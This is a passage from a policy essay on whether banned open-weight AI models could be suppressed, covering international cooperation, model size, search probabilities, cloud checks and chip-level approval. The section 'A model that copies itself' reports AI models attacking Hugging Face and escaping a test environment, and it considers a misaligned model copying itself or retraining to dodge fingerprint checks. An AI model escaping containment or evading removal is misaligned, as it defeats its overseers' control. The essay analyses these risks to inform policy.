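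Agreement among states would be the weakest part of such a regime. Governments broadly agree on CSAM because none of them gains from its spread, whereas China gains influence from its open-weight models. According to the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, President Xi Jinping urged other countries in July 2026 to seize the "historic opportunity" of open-source AI. Brookings' *Why open weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* warns that an American ban on Chinese models could also provoke retaliation.

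China's position may be changing, however. Uren and Sharma mention reports that Beijing is considering export controls on its companies' most advanced weights. MacCarthy thinks the two governments could cooperate against specific dangerous models, since they already work together against child abuse networks. That seems possible for a model that plainly helps terrorists make biological weapons, but much less likely for one that is good at hacking, which both governments might want to keep for themselves.

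### Why size matters

The largest models are the easiest to suppress. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights and is a download of about 1.56 terabytes, according to iGeeksBlog's *Kimi K3’s open weights are here*. It has 400 times as many weights as a 7-billion-weight model, and downloading it takes about three and a half hours over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. Notebookcheck suggests running it on an Nvidia server with 1,440 gigabytes of graphics memory, slightly less than the size of the download. Few people own such a machine, so most users must rent one or pay a company that runs the model for them.

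*Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report by the US Commerce Department's NTIA, also linked model size to takedown requests, because large and heavily used models are more likely to run in commercial data centres, where a legal order can reach them. But the agency warned that people can keep sharing weights after a site removes them. The French company Mistral AI originally released one of its models, Mixtral 8x7B, over BitTorrent.

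Storing a large model is also much easier than running it. Kimi K3 fits on a single portable drive, so someone could keep a copy until suitable hardware became cheaper.

Small models are far harder to suppress than large ones. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) found that some of the ten most downloaded open-weight text models were about 400 times larger than others. A model with 7 billion weights takes up about 3.5 gigabytes when each weight is rounded to 4 bits, and it runs on an ordinary laptop without an internet connection, so no intermediary is involved once somebody has the file. Large models can also be distilled into small ones. Notebookcheck hopes that distilled versions of Kimi K3 will run on home computers, and a fingerprint of the original weights might not match them.

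The commercial value of AI models is an obstacle to suppressing them, whatever their size. American start-ups and larger companies widely use Chinese open-weight models, and Moonshot reportedly tripled its revenue from paid access to its models after releasing Kimi K3. A cloud company that stops running a popular model loses paying customers, whereas an image host loses nothing of value by deleting CSAM. A ban would need the help of Hugging Face and Microsoft, which signed the letter against prohibition.

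### When 99 per cent is not enough

Removing 99 per cent of the copies of an abuse image means that far fewer people see it, and each viewing prevented reduces the harm to the victim, even though some harm remains. Removing most copies gives less protection against a model that can help one group cause a catastrophe, because the group needs only one copy.

Suppose that *n* copies exist and that searchers find each one with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that they find every copy is

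P = pⁿ.

With *p* at 0.99, the results are as follows.

| Copies | Copies missed on average | Chance of finding them all |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 90% |
| 100 | 1 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.004% |

The searchers would need about a 99.93 per cent chance of finding each copy to have even a 50 per cent chance of finding all 1,000. A popular open-weight model probably has far more copies than that.

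The assumption of independence is wrong in two ways, which have opposite effects on the chance of finding every copy. Many copies would be found or missed together, which raises that chance. If the 1,000 copies were in ten data centres, and inspectors found either every copy in a centre or none, the chance would be 0.99¹⁰, or 90 per cent.

But some copies are much better hidden than others, which hurts. Suppose that 990 copies are on public websites, where searchers find each with a probability of 0.9999, and the other ten are on disconnected drives, where the probability is 0.01. The average is still 0.99, but the chance of finding all of them is

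0.9999⁹⁹⁰ × 0.01¹⁰ ≈ 10⁻²⁰,

which is zero for all practical purposes. This is the more realistic picture of the last few copies, because the people most determined to keep a banned model would take the most trouble to hide it. A missed copy can also become a thousand new ones within days, so the search would never be over.

### What partial suppression could achieve

Sceptics conclude that a ban would be pointless. Uko wrote in *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* (2026) that downloadable weights could make an American ban nearly impossible to enforce. MacCarthy quotes the AI reporter Tony Peng, who argues that a ban would stop only legitimate users, while bad actors abroad would still download the files.

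MacCarthy replies that governments ban guns and child abuse imagery even though some people break those laws. He expects a banned model to become as unattractive to ordinary companies and users as anything else on the dark web. The comparison with guns is weak because guns, unlike model weights, can't be copied quickly in large numbers. CSAM is a better comparison, and it suggests that a ban would mainly deter people who aren't very determined.

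Such people may account for much of the risk. Suppose that a million people have a model and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a disaster with it. The chance of at least one disaster is 99.995 per cent. If suppression leaves 10,000 copies and the remaining owners are no more dangerous than the rest were, the chance falls to

1 − (1 − 0.00001)¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5 per cent.

The value of partial suppression depends more on who keeps a copy of the model than on how many copies are removed. Removing most copies could greatly reduce the chance of harm even if 10,000 survived, but it would hardly change that chance if the people who kept their copies were the ones who intended harm.

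Partial suppression would probably be worthwhile against fraud, harassment and the production of abuse images, because many people commit these offences, often with little technical skill, and the total harm depends roughly on their number. Taking a model off the main sites would also slow the volunteers who improve it. Making a model as large as Moonshot's Kimi K3 usable on cheaper machines takes people who compress it, fix faults and share the results. When K3 was released, LM Studio, a popular program for running models at home, did not yet list an official version. A ban might prevent much of this work if it came in the first few weeks, but most of the work would be done within a year.

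Suppressing a leaked model would mainly delay its use for hacking. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute found that leading open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by four to seven months on cybersecurity tasks, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. If the most capable closed model leaked, comparable open-weight models might appear about half a year later, so suppressing the leaked copies could gain little more time than that unless governments also stopped the later releases. Half a year would still help defenders find and repair flaws before attackers exploit them.

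Partial suppression offers much less protection against a small, competent group that wants to start an epidemic. Such a group can plan for months, needs only one copy of the weights, and would probably accept the trouble of finding a hidden source. Suppression might stop a lone amateur who gives up easily, but it would do nothing about a hostile intelligence service, which could have saved the weights on the day of release.

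### A model that copies itself

All these estimates assume that people decide where the copies go. But a misaligned model, meaning one that pursues goals its developers did not intend, might copy itself to other computers, and a ban on possession would not deter it. Removing only some of the copies would also achieve much less, because a single surviving copy could start spreading again even if nobody wanted it.

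In December 2025 the UK AI Security Institute reported that skills related to self-replication were increasing but that it had no evidence of harmful or spontaneous behaviour, according to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report*. The OpenAI models' attack on Hugging Face came seven months later. MacCarthy adds that Kimi K3 also escaped from a test environment but did not break into anyone else's systems. Neither account describes a model copying its own weights to a new machine, but escaping from a test environment is a step towards doing so.

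The CSAM regime is far too slow to stop a model that can move between servers, because companies take an average of 2.6 days to act on a removal notice from NCMEC. A capable model might also retrain itself until its fingerprint no longer matched, or train a successor that shared none of its weights.

The model's size would again be the main help. A model as large as Kimi K3 would be very hard to run on thousands of hijacked laptops. It would need data-centre hardware, and cloud companies might notice it or at least cut off the accounts paying for it. *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem* (danielms, 2026) argues that today's open-weight models lack both the ability and the computing power for runaway self-improvement. Its writer works for a company that serves such models and so has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but the point about computing power is sound. It would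 apply much less to a future model that could do the same damage on a cheap machine.

### Checks at cloud providers

A ban on a large model would be most effective at cloud companies, which could turn away a large share of the potential users of a model that needs a data centre. Some people have their own hardware and others can use foreign providers, so MacCarthy goes too far when he writes that bad actors "would have to" use a site like Hugging Face or rent servers from companies such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft.

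The easiest step would be for companies to stop offering the banned model as a service. They know which models they sell, so they don't have to inspect anyone's files. The Trump administration has reportedly considered an executive order that would make American companies liable for hosting Chinese models, and the threat of liability might be enough to make them stop.

Finding the model on servers that customers rent and manage themselves is harder. A provider could fingerprint each large model file when a customer stores it or loads it onto a graphics chip, then check the fingerprint against a list. This would take little computation because tools like modelDNA read only a small sample of the weights. A person would still have to review each match before the provider shut anything down, since a customer's model might be running a hospital's records system.

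The privacy objection is serious. Many organisations choose open-weight models so that no outside company can see what they are doing. NTIA gives healthcare and finance as examples, and Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 partly to keep details of the attack on its own machines. A fingerprint would show which model a customer had built on, which may be a trade secret, though it would not reveal patients' records or a bank's transactions. To take a fingerprint, the provider would also need access to files that customers now often encrypt, and that access could be used for other purposes. Some server chips can keep their memory secret from the company that owns them. Cloud companies sell this as a security feature, and a scanning rule would require them to weaken it or make an exception.

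American courts might also object to a law that ordered cloud companies to inspect every customer's files, because it would raise the same Fourth Amendment problem as an order to scan private messages. Making inspection a condition of renting the most powerful hardware might be easier to defend, particularly if it applied only to the few customers who rent enough to run a very large model.

### Hardware that runs only approved models

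A more drastic proposal is to build the check into the chips. Casper and colleagues discuss hardware locking, which ties a model to specific secure hardware. The hardware verifies a certificate before it runs the model, so a stolen copy of the weights would be useless on any other machine. They consider it as a way to release a model in stages, but expect it to improve safety only in niche applications at best. It also needs specialised equipment that smaller developers may be unable to afford.

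Hardware locking protects a model whose developer has prepared it in advance. To suppress weights already in circulation, chipmakers would have to build processors that run only officially approved models, a much more sweeping measure. Chips that blocked only a list of banned models would be less intrusive, but they would have the same trouble with derivatives as any other list, and owners would have to keep the list up to date.

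An approval rule would also burden much ordinary work. Every round of fine-tuning produces new weights, so a student who adjusted a model ten times in an afternoon would need ten approvals. Exempting small changes would solve that problem but would also let through modified copies of the banned model.

Whoever issued the approvals would control nearly all use of AI, which is a security risk. A government could refuse to approve a foreign competitor's model or a model that criticised the government. A thief who stole the key used to sign approvals could authorise any model, and a fault in the system could shut down lawful models everywhere at once. The system would also raise a privacy problem similar to that of client-side scanning, because people's own machines would check what they ran. If the chips reported refusals, the issuer would learn who had tried to run which models.

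Even if the check on new chips worked perfectly, the rule would take years to have much effect, because the processors already in use don't have it. Their owners could keep running the banned model until the equipment wore out. Chipmakers also have little reason to add the check voluntarily, and Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, organised the letter in defence of open weights.

Developers have other ways to keep control, but must also choose these before release. They can withhold some of a model's layers and run those on their own servers, although attackers may be able to reconstruct the missing part. They could in principle release the weights in an encrypted form that works only with their cooperation. Existing methods can handle models with tens of millions of weights, but Kimi K3 has tens of thousands of times as many.
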